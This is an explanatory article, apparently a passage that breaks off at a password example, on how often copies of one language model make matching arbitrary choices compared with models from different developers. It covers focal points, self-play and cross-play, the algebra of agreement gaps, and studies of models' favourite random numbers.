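# How often copies of one language model make matching choices, compared with models from different developers

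## What is being compared, and why

Two agents must each name a whole number from 1 to 100 without talking to each other beforehand, and they win a prize only if they name the same number. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game because the players are rewarded only for matching, and every match is worth the same. People can play it, and so can language models, which are programs like those behind ChatGPT and Claude that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The two players may be runs of the same model or of models built by different companies, and researchers have begun to measure how often the answers match in each case.

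If two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 at random, they match one time in a hundred. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) count 10,000 possible pairs of answers, of which 100 win. Each winning pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their answer if the other doesn't. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer 17 to 62, and the choice is arbitrary in the sense that the options have no relevant difference in value. Yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon and colleagues note.

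### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling made such problems famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In one of his examples, a couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Simply predicting where his wife will go does not help the husband, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go, and that depends on his prediction of her. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called this a focal point, a term that covers any option that stands out so that people who cannot communicate tend to settle on it.

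He tried a set of puzzles like this on an informal sample of respondents, who did much better than chance. When asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time (economists call this probability the coordination index), compared with 50% if they tossed coins. On a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner, which by itself makes a match more than five times as likely as ticking at random. When asked to write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. For a meeting in New York with no set place or time, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

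Uniqueness partly explains why an option stands out. On one of Schelling's maps, which showed many crossroads but only one house, eleven respondents went to the house and met, while four others each went to a different crossroads. But he also wrote that prominence depends on "time and place and who the people are". He suspected that Grand Central succeeded partly because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut. He also remarked that only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. A focal point therefore depends on the players as well as the options. The players need enough shared background to find the same option obvious, and each needs some reason to think the other shares it.

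Strangers who meet once can use a focal point, but people who face the same problem repeatedly usually rely on a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of acting that works only if the partner follows the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, which analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Suppose two people want to dine together and can choose between two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. If they meet every week and always go to the same one, they have a convention.

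Driving on the right works the same way. It perpetuates itself because a driver who keeps left while everyone else keeps right will cause a collision, and it is arbitrary because keeping left would work equally well if everyone did it. Lewis's definition captures this arbitrariness by requiring an incompatible alternative that people would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did. He also required participants to know that such an alternative exists. Another philosopher, Tyler Burge, objected that an isolated society's language is conventional even if its members believe it is the only possible one. Burge's looser notion suits artificial agents better, since an agent can act on a convention without any sign that it treats the convention as one of several. Such an agent also has no warning that a stranger may follow a different convention.

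### Self-play and cross-play

This happened with game-playing agents some years before researchers looked for it in language models. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score as feedback. Usually an agent trains with itself as its partner, which is called self-play, and testers then score it with that same partner. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how well such an agent would play with a partner from a separate training run, with no chance to talk or practise first. They were thinking of cases like self-driving cars from different firms, which must deal with one another in traffic situations that are new to all of them.

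Hu and colleagues' simplest example has ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they score 1 point if they pull the same one. Strangers can do no better than pull at random, which scores 0.1 points on average. Now suppose that matching on one of the levers scores only 0.9. Agents that learn by self-play avoid that lever, because a pair that practises together can settle on one of the other nine and score the full point every time. Which of the nine they settle on depends on chance during training, and when the researchers paired agents from separate runs, the agents failed to coordinate. Two strangers who thought the problem through would both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest and a sure 0.9 is far better than the 0.11 they could expect from guessing among the other nine.

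The same problem arises on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the design of the neural network and the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a training run), and then paired each agent with the others from the same method. They called this cross-play, a term that now covers any test of an agent with an independently made partner. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the best learning method for Hanabi at the time. SAD agents played very well with copies of themselves but very badly with one another. In one pair, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard the first card" to the agent that gave it and "play the second card" to the agent that received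 it. Each meaning had worked in the training run that produced it, so neither was a mistake.

Other-Play, the remedy the paper is named after, randomly relabels the game for each player separately during training. In Hanabi, this shuffles the colours, so one player's blue may be the other's red, and the players cannot benefit from a rule such as "blue means discard". Hu and colleagues also tried an auxiliary task in which the agent predicted whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown.

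| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores barely differ from row to row, so nobody could have used them to tell which agents would cooperate with a stranger. This is why the second test was needed. Agents with better cross-play scores also seem to play better with people. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Still, shuffling the colours does not remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", and shuffling leaves this rule intact because it treats all colours alike.

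Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that standard training methods still produce arbitrary conventions that break down with unfamiliar partners. This failure is usually measured as the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained from one codebase with different seeds are a fair stand-in for agents from different developers. They wrote many versions of Other-Play that differed in technical detail, kept the eleven that played Yokai, a newer test game, well enough, and paired the resulting agents. Agents of the same version scored 4.89 on average and agents of different versions scored 4.85, so there was no meaningful loss. The result is encouraging for Other-Play, but it covers only one game, and the imagined developers all used the same training rule, whereas the makers of language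 models start with no such agreement.

### What common text might supply

Hu and colleagues point out that human focal points typically come from labels that mean something to both players because of a shared past. Their lever game deliberately leaves such labels out, so nothing distinguishes one 1-point lever from another. A language model, however, reads a description of the game in words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an additional source of coordination that the older kind of agent found very hard to use. If the description calls one lever red and gives the others no colour, a language model can use that difference to choose.

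The shared-data hypothesis starts from the fact that developers train their models on much the same text, most of it written by people, including people who say heads before tails and who meet at noon. If a common background makes the same option obvious to two players, this text may have given models from different companies the same focal points. The models could then be compatible without any agreement between their developers. That would be convenient, because Other-Play helps only when every designer has adopted it in advance.

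Each developer's model may also have its own conventions. Companies differ in how they select text and in post-training, which turns a model pretrained on text into an assistant. In an arbitrary choice the payoffs do not favour any option, so a small difference in training might lead one model to choose 50 and another to choose 100. Aharon and colleagues warn that agents built on different models may fail to coordinate for this reason, even where each is competent on its own. Commercial incentives may also encourage separate conventions. Hayler and colleagues mention that providers may optimise a model to work well with instances of itself, for example when it splits a job among several sub-agents. That amounts to self-play, which is how the private conventions arose in Hanabi.

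The two possibilities can both be true, and the answer may well differ from task to task. Training text that developers have in common might lead every model to the same choice between heads and tails, while the choice of a number or the meaning of a signal might depend on chance details of each developer's training.

The comparison matters wherever agents from several developers have to share something. Hayler and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a coding tool in which agents that run on different companies' models work on the same code. Many decisions in a codebase are arbitrary, such as what to call a new function, but the parts fit together only if all the agents make the same choice. Two agents may also visit the same website in different languages, and then even a simple rule such as alphabetical order can give them different answers. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve develop their vehicles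 independently, but the vehicles have to share the road. In traffic, sometimes one car has to go and the other has to wait, so matching choices can be a problem. Two identical cars that meet in a narrow passage may both go or both wait.

### Copies, siblings and models from different developers

Copies are separate runs of one model. They share no memory but have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Copies can still answer the same question differently because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness. Unless a developer has trained them for it, two copies have never practised a number-matching game together, unlike self-play teams in Hanabi, which practise until their signals work. Without such training, any match beyond chance must come from the tendencies their shared weights give them.

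A model family is a set of related models from one developer, such as the versions of Meta's Llama. Models in a family probably share much of their training text and post-training methods, but they are not copies of one another because their weights differ. A test that pairs two Llama versions therefore gives little evidence about how often copies match, or how often models from different developers do. If a mixed group contains many models from the same family, frequent agreement within the group may reveal little about compatibility between different companies' models.

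Self-agreement is the probability that two copies of one model make the same choice, and cross-agreement is the probability that two different models do. The agreement gap is average self-agreement minus average cross-agreement on the same tasks. If one model always answers 50 in the number game and another always answers 100, copies of each model always match each other and never match the other model, so the gap is 1, the maximum. If both models always answer 50, the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 if both models spread their answers evenly over all 100 numbers, because any two answers then have a 1% chance of matching, whether they come from the same model or different ones. A small gap therefore supports the shared-data hypothesis only where the models also agree well above chance.

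## How agreement within and between models is measured

A researcher can estimate a model's probability distribution over answers by asking it the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and recording how often it gives each answer. Model A might choose the first of three options 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, written (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If players choose independently, the chance that they match depends only on their distributions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic player as a rule that turns an input into a distribution over actions. The definition includes the input because the same model may have a different distribution when the prompt is worded differently.

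Let pᵢ be the probability that model A chooses option i, and qᵢ the probability that model B does. Two copies of A both choose option i with probability pᵢ², so the probability that they match is Σpᵢ², where Σ means the sum over all options.

Self-agreement of A = Σ pᵢ²

Cross-agreement of A and B = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Suppose B's distribution is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Then A's self-agreement is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and B's is 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.54. Their cross-agreement is 0.16 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.24. The average of the two self-agreements is 0.60, so the agreement gap is 0.36.

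### Why the average gap cannot be negative

The gap has a simple form, which follows from writing out the average self-agreement and subtracting the cross-agreement:

½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²) − Σ pᵢqᵢ = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

In the example, the two models differ by 0.6 on the first option, 0.6 on the second and 0 on the third. Half the sum of the squared differences is (0.36 + 0.36) / 2, which is again 0.36.

In a symmetric task with independent choices, the match rate between copies of the same model, averaged over two models, is at least as high as the match rate between those two models. The difference is half the sum of the squared differences between their choice probabilities, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The same holds for an average over many questions or many pairs of models. Because this follows from algebra, an experiment is needed only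 to measure how large the difference is.

The rule applies to the average self-agreement of the two models, so one of them may still match the other more often than it matches its own copy. Suppose A chooses between two options with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and B with probabilities (1, 0). Two copies of A match with probability 0.52, but A matches B with probability 0.60 because B always chooses A's more likely option. Two copies of B always match, so the average self-agreement is 0.76, which is 0.16 higher than the agreement between A and B.

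Models that choose at random have no gap, so a small gap does not prove that two models are compatible. Ballestero and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly at random among n options guarantees a match rate of 1/n against any partner, and that no other strategy guarantees a higher rate. The gap also cannot exceed the average self-agreement, so it cannot be large on a task where copies rarely match.

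Models with similar distributions may also match rarely. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that the probability of two agents matching is at most the overlap of their distributions, which is the sum, over the options, of the smaller of the two agents' probabilities. For the models in the first example, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, well above their cross-agreement of 0.24. Agents reach this limit only in special cases, such as when both always make the same choice. Two models that spread their answers evenly over the same long list overlap completely but almost never match.

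### Where the identity fails

The algebra assumes that each model uses one distribution with every partner. If the players have different roles, a model has a separate distribution for each role, and these may not match. Hayler and colleagues use a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a lamp, and the other guesses the animal. If A lights the lamp for a cat but takes a lit lamp to mean a dog, and B does the opposite in both roles, two copies of A always misunderstand each other, as do two copies of B. But A and B always understand each other, whichever one sends, so the gap is −1.

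In general, if p and q are the two models' distributions in one role and p′ and q′ are their distributions in the other, the gap becomes ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(p′ᵢ − q′ᵢ), which can be positive or negative. Hayler and colleagues score each pair of different models in both arrangements and average the two scores. This treats both models equally but does not guarantee a positive gap. So if copies do better than pairs of different models in games with roles, that is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the formula.

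*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how often two copies of a model with the same prompt choose the same action in a version of matching pennies, a two-player game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With two options, this rate is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model chooses the first option. The rate is one half for a model that chooses both options equally often and one for a model that always chooses the same option. A model can behave quite differently in the two roles, called Row and Column, even when the options are the same. In one variant of the game, copies of Qwen3.8 27B that reasoned before choosing agreed in 99% of pairs as Row and 58% as Column.

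The identity also fails if a model's choices depend on what it is told about its partner. A might always answer 50 when its prompt describes the partner as a stranger, but try a cleverer and less consistent strategy when the prompt describes the partner as a copy. Its self-agreement and cross-agreement then come from different distributions, while the identity assumes they come from the same one. Hayler and colleagues found shifts of this kind in their signalling game. For the identity to hold, an experimenter has to describe the partner the same way in both conditions, or record answers once and pair them afterwards.

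### The coordination index

Researchers have only samples of answers, and they estimate these probabilities by counting. Suppose a group of n players chooses among m options and mⱼ of them choose option j. A player drawn at random has chosen j with probability mⱼ/n, and a second player, drawn from the remaining n − 1, has chosen it too with probability (mⱼ − 1)/(n − 1). Adding up the products gives the coordination index:

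CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Subtracting 1 prevents an answer from matching itself. If fifty runs gave fifty different answers, squaring the shares and adding them up would give a match rate of 2%, although no two runs agreed. Ballestero and colleagues use this formula for self-agreement. For two different models, they multiply the two models' shares of each answer and don't subtract 1, since no run can be paired with itself.

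Sampling error can make the estimated gap slightly negative, although the true gap cannot be below zero. Suppose two models each say heads five times and tails five times. The estimated self-agreement is 40/90, or 0.44, and the estimated cross-agreement is 0.50, so the gap is about −0.06. With fifty answers each, split evenly, the gap shrinks to about −0.01.

A match rate of 0.4 is low for a choice between heads and tails but very high for a choice among a hundred numbers. The normalised coordination index corrects for this by multiplying the match rate by the number of options. Random choice then scores about 1 however many options there are, and perfect agreement scores the number of options. Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give a match rate of 0.75 and a normalised index of 1.5, out of a possible 2. A normalised index of 2 therefore means perfect agreement on a question with two options,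 but only a 40% match rate on a question with five. Ballestero and colleagues report the plain match rate for open questions, such as "name a city", which have no agreed number of options.

### Pick, guess and coordinate

Two models may match because they share a habit or because each is trying to match the other. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran experiments on people that help to separate these causes. They gave participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham the same lists of options under different instructions. Under "pick", participants simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to name what a randomly assigned partner would choose, and under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option.

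Agreement under "pick" measures shared habit, because nobody gains from matching. Any rise in agreement from "pick" to "coordinate" measures how much trying to match adds. Under "guess", the coordination index is the chance that two guessers name the same option, which can be high even when their guesses are wrong.

Bardsley and colleagues tested two theories of focal points against each other. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players coordinate through common beliefs about which option people are inclined to choose before they think about it. According to team reasoning, players look for a rule that would serve them both if both followed it. Such a rule could single out an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake, so a choice that is rare under "pick" and common under "coordinate" suggests team reasoning. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and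 the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

Aharon and colleagues adapted the three instructions for language models, using the fourteen questions from each city. Their "pick" prompt shows a point value beside each option and states that the model's earnings depend only on its own choice. The other two prompts pair the model with "another LLM" (a large language model) and reward a correct guess and a match, respectively. Ballestero and colleagues keep the picking and matching conditions but replace the guessing condition with a reward for choosing differently. They call agreement without an incentive "primary" monoculture and any adjustment in response to the incentive "strategic" monoculture.

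### Design choices that change the result

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At temperature zero the model always takes the word it rates most probable, so copies with the same prompt give nearly the same answer, though small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculation can still change it. Self-agreement near 1 at this temperature therefore results from the setting. Yuan and colleagues found this sameness to be a drawback in a task where two copies had to divide eight balls between them and lost a turn whenever both reached for the same one. At temperature zero no pair finished, even with one copy labelled Leader and the other Follower.

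Temperature can greatly change the gap between self-agreement and cross-agreement. Suppose two models choose between two options with probabilities (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). Self-agreement is 0.505, cross-agreement is 0.495 and the gap is 0.01. If temperature zero makes each model always choose the option it slightly prefers, self-agreement rises to 1, cross-agreement falls to 0, and two nearly identical models have the largest possible gap. If both models had slightly preferred the same option, cross-agreement would have risen to 1 instead. Ballestero and colleagues used each model's default or recommended temperature, then reran ten of their sixteen models at the lowest and highest settings. The lowest setting significantly raised self-agreement under all three instructions, while the highest lowered it, but not significantly.

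Randomness also depends on how the model arrives at its answer. In the Row role of the matching pennies variant above, copies of Qwen3.8 27B agreed in 77% of pairs when they answered immediately, in 99% when they reasoned first, and in 50% when they could also consult a randomiser. Comparing one study's self-agreement with another's cross-agreement is therefore of almost no use unless the models worked under the same conditions.

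The order of the options matters because some models tend to pick the first one. If a model always picks the first of five options, two copies that see the same order always match, but copies that each see their own random order match one time in five. Two models from different companies that both pick the first option will also always match on a fixed list, even if they have no shared preference for what is on it. Aharon and colleagues ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders and pooled the 90 answers. If the three orders happened to put three different options first, a model that always picks the first would score about 0.33 on the pooled answers, although its copies agree completely within each order. The pooled score is the better guide for agents that may see the same options in different orders. Ballestero and colleagues avoided the problem by offering no list.

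When questions are open-ended, a program that compares strings of characters counts "New York", "NYC" and "New York City" as three different answers. Copies of one model spell and format their answers in similar ways, so exact matching will tend to miss more agreement between different models than between copies, which exaggerates the gap. Ballestero and colleagues removed accents, special characters and capitals, corrected misspellings by hand, and then used GPT-5 to merge plurals, acronyms and alternative names. About 4% of the responses did not follow the required format. A second model interpreted these where it could, and the researchers excluded the remaining 2% or so.

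Pooling answers from different models in one family distorts the figures in the other direction. Aharon and colleagues merge the answers of each family's models before calculating scores for the Llama and Qwen families. The Llama group contains three models with 90 answers each per question, so two answers drawn from the merged set come from the same model only about a third of the time. If each model always repeated one answer, and that answer differed from the other two models' answers, every model would have a self-agreement of 1 but the family would score 0.33. A family score is a legitimate measure of how well related models coordinate, but it understates how often copies of one model match when the models' answer distributions differ.

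### Degrees of independence

Copies of one model are the least independent models to compare because their weights are identical. Training again from the same code with a new seed produces different weights. Reimplementing the same training method changes the code as well. Models from different developers may differ in every respect, including the selection of training text, network design and post-training. If two companies' models choose differently, that alone doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

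Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents in the game Yokai scored almost as well with partners from other implementations as with partners trained from different seeds of the same implementation. They built 22 implementations, which differed in details such as network type, number of layers, initial weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds, for a total of 176 agents. They discarded the eleven implementations whose agents scored below 5 with themselves, because a poor cross-play score from an incompetent player is little evidence about its conventions. For the remaining agents, the 95% confidence interval for the average cross-play score was 4.61 to 5.17 within an implementation and 4.75 to 4.94 across implementations.

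In one implementation studied by Wolski and colleagues, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. When every agent plays every other, a few unusual ones appear in many of the pairings, so the pairings are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore let each seed contribute only one pairing per implementation when they estimated the uncertainty. The same problem arises when comparing language models. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and a single unusual model affects fifteen of them.

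The name of a test may not show which degree of independence a study has reached. Hayler and colleagues distinguish text agents, which a researcher asks for each move in turn, from code agents, which write a program that plays all the roles. For text agents, "self-play" in their paper means two runs of one model, which are copies in the sense used here. They treat one written program as the counterpart of one training run, so for code agents "self-play" means a single program playing both sides. This doesn't test whether two copies of the model would write compatible programs. They test that by pairing two programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions, and they report the result under "cross-play".

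### Match rates in a mixed population

Outside an experiment, an agent may meet copies of itself on some occasions and other models on the rest. If a share w of all agents run on model A, the remainder run on model B, and partners meet at random, both partners run on A with probability w², both on B with probability (1 − w)², and one on each with probability 2w(1 − w). The expected match rate is then:

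w² × (self-agreement of A) + (1 − w)² × (self-agreement of B) + 2w(1 − w) × (cross-agreement)

For the first pair of models in this section, with equal shares, this gives 0.165 + 0.135 + 0.12 = 0.42. If every agent met only copies of itself, the rate would be 0.60. The loss from mixing is always 2w(1 − w) times the agreement gap, here 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. It is largest when the shares are equal.

With more models, the same rule means multiplying each pair's two shares by their agreement and adding up the results. Cross-agreement soon gets most of the weight, since in a population of ten equally common models, nine in ten meetings are between different models. The main analysis of Aharon and colleagues used three Llamas, two Qwens and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models. If these were equally common, about 14% of random meetings would be between copies of the same model, 20% between different models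 from the same developer and 65% between models from different developers.

The average also hides differences between users of the two models. If 90% of agents run on A, an agent that runs on A matches its partner 62% of the time and an agent that runs on B only 27% of the time, although B's self-agreement is 0.54. A user of B could more than double their match rate by switching to A, which is a reason to switch even if A has no other advantage. With these distributions, A gives a higher match rate than B only if more than about 42% of agents run on A.

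## Arbitrary choices made without a partner in mind

If two models both answer 7 when a user asks each for a number from 1 to 10, they have matched without trying to. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they can conclude that models are coordinating on purpose. Two models that already match nine times in ten can improve only slightly by thinking about each other. Accidental matches come from the models' own tendencies, so they are also relevant to the shared-data hypothesis.

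### Open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such habits and covers more than 70 models. To get questions that people really ask, the researchers began with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4o picked out the 26,070 that allow many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and the main experiment used 100 of them. Three people judged each question in a sample of 100. At least two of the three called 89 of the questions open-ended, and in about a third of the judgements, the person estimated that there were more than twenty reasonable answers.

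Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1.0. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning as a direction in space. They measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same. Answers paired at random from the whole pool, mostly from different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

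One model's answers to the same question were far more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, at temperature 2.0, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. The table gives the figures, multiplied by 100, for one large model from each of five developers. The diagonal shows each model compared with itself.

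| | GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | 88.2 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 88.7 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | | 86.3 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | | | | 85.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-Max | | | | | 89.7 |

The diagonal averages 87.7 and the other cells average 77.7, so copies are about ten points more alike than models from different developers. Only the size of this difference is a finding, because average cosine similarity follows the same algebra as match rates, with each model's average direction replacing its list of probabilities.

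Knowing who developed a model does little to predict which other models it resembles. GPT-4o's November 2024 release was almost as similar to DeepSeek-V3 (81.4) as to GPT-4o's own August release (82.2). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more similar to DeepSeek-V3 (76.0) than to Anthropic's earlier Claude 3 Haiku (74.0). Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question from a pool of 25 models. On average, those answers came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

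These figures are not match rates, because two answers can be similar without making the same choice. An average similarity of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of pairs match, and it could occur even if no two answers were identical. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of their answers clustered around "time is a river" and a smaller group around "time is a weaver". Two agents trying to match would often pick the same image but usually not the same sentence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a phone case, but their full descriptions differed. Some of the similarity also comes from answering the same question, since any two descriptions of a phone case share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues warn that the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs is not a baseline for answers to the same prompt.

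### Picking a number

Numbers avoid this difficulty because 42 and 47 are plainly different answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked six models from five developers for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. Each model answered 200 times at temperature 1.0, so a truly random source would have given each number about twice.

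| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers given | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 77.5% | 15 | 0.60–0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.13–0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.02–0.08 |

The last column follows from the other three. GPT-4o's favourite number alone contributes 0.775² = 0.60 to its self-agreement. The remaining 22.5% of its answers are spread over fourteen other numbers, each given at least once, and add little more than 0.02 however they are divided. The range of possible values is wider for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 because their favourites account for less of the total.

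The same reasoning puts bounds on how often different models match. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash have the same most common answer, so their probability of matching is at least 0.775 × 0.91, and it works out to about 0.71. GPT-4o would therefore match Gemini more often than it matches another copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answers 47, while Llama 3.3 answers 53 in 89% of cases, so they can match at most 11% of the time.

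Average self-agreement over the six models lies between 0.56 and 0.60. Average cross-agreement over the fifteen pairs lies between 0.05 and 0.23. The upper limit of 0.23 assumes that the less common answers, which the paper does not list, match as often as possible. The agreement gap on this task is therefore at least 0.33. Copies of most of these models would often match in the number game without trying to, while most mixed pairs would rarely match. GPT-5.4 is the exception, since its answers vary so much that two copies match at most 8% of the time.

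When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it still favoured one number, giving 37 in 52% of calls. When asked for a fair coin flip, it said heads 85% of the time, which gives a self-agreement of 0.745. Schelling's respondents, who were trying to match each other, did so at almost the same rate when choosing heads or tails.

Models from different developers agree much more when the range is smaller. GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found the same favourite in most of a set of models with public weights and at most 8 billion weights each. Ansari calculated the models' probabilities directly instead of drawing samples. The method multiplies the probabilities of the pieces of text that spell a number by the probability that the model stops there, so that an answer of 17 doesn't also count as an answer of 1.

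Ansari tested eighteen models trained to follow instructions, each with two prompt formats. Three of the 36 model-format combinations rarely produced a bare number, which leaves 33. The last column of the table gives the coordination index for these 33, calculated from the number each one produced most often.

| Range | Commonest favourite | Combinations that favour it | Chance of a shared favourite |
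|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 0.83 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 0.72 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 0.21 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 0.18 |

The drop between ten and twenty options is steep. Even so, 0.18 is eighteen times the rate expected if favourites were chosen at random from 1 to 100, so these models tend to favour the same numbers. A few of the pairs are the same model with two prompt formats, and others are models from the same family, but neither group is large enough to explain the pattern.

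People also favour 7, though less strongly. In older surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people named it when asked for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Ansari's models also resemble people partly in what they avoid. They almost never choose the first or last number of a range, and when choosing from 1 to 100 they avoid multiples of 10 almost entirely. A model asked for a random number therefore tends to avoid 1, 50 and 100, which people often choose when they want to match each other. Even a model that understood the difference between the two tasks would have to drop this habit to choose those numbers.

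Even copies of one model may not share a favourite answer if users write to them in different languages. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) collected 100 answers per language to a request for a number from 1 to 10. At temperature 2.0, GPT-4o-mini returned 7 every time in English, 92% of the time in Hindi and 34% of the time in Japanese. At those rates, two copies asked in English would always match, while one asked in English and one in Japanese would match about a third of the time.

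### How concentration produces agreement

All these results depend on how concentrated each model's answers are and whether the two models favour the same answer. Suppose model A gives its favourite answer with probability p and model B gives its own with probability q, both above one half. If the favourites are the same, the models match with probability at least pq. If they differ, the models match with probability at most p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which they reach only if each model gives the other's favourite whenever it doesn't give its own. With p = q = 0.9, the lower bound for models with the same favourite is 0.81, and the upper bound for models with different favourites is 0.18. As p and q approach 1, these bounds approach 1 and 0 respectively.

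The more a model concentrates its choices on one answer, the more often its copies match, whichever answer that is. Models from different developers match more often only if they favour the same answer. If they favour different answers, they can match less often than they would by choosing at random, or not at all.

Ansari's figures for numbers from 1 to 30 include both near-total agreement and near-total disagreement between different models. Google's Gemma 3 4B gives 17 with probability 0.9996, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B gives it with probability 0.98. Their cross-agreement is 0.98, practically the same as their average self-agreement. Google's smaller Gemma 3 1B gives 15 with probability 0.997. It matches Gemma 3 4B less than once in a thousand tries, but it matches Qwen3 1.7B, which also usually gives 15, 99% of the time.

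The same models had almost no favourites before instruction tuning, a part of post-training. No number had a probability above 0.07 in the untuned Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 4B, so neither two copies of one model nor the mixed pair could match more than 7% of the time. Tuning gave both models the same strong favourite, so they then matched almost every time on this question. But it reduced the match rate between the two Gemma models from roughly 3%, about what chance gives with thirty options, to less than 0.1%.

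On the 1 to 30 task, models from the same developer shared a favourite number less often than models from different developers. Ansari lists the favourites of fifteen tuned models from five developers under one prompt format. The favourites matched in 5 of the 32 pairs from the same developer (16%) and 22 of the 73 pairs from different developers (30%). Eight of the fifteen models are Qwens, so this is weak evidence that models from the same developer agree less often, but it is better evidence that they do not always make the same choice.

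Two models with the same favourite answer will still rarely match if one of them seldom chooses it. OLMo 2 7B and SmolLM2 1.7B, which come from different developers, both favour 17, but SmolLM2 chooses it only 7% of the time. SmolLM2 gives no other answer more often, so no partner could match it more than 7% of the time.

### Inventing a password

There are far more possible passwords than numbers from 1 to 100, so a match by chance is practically impossible. The security company Irregular gave three models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each, each time in a new conversation and at temperature 0.7. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* lists one password from every run (the first when GPT-5.2 suggested several), so readers can count matches directly.

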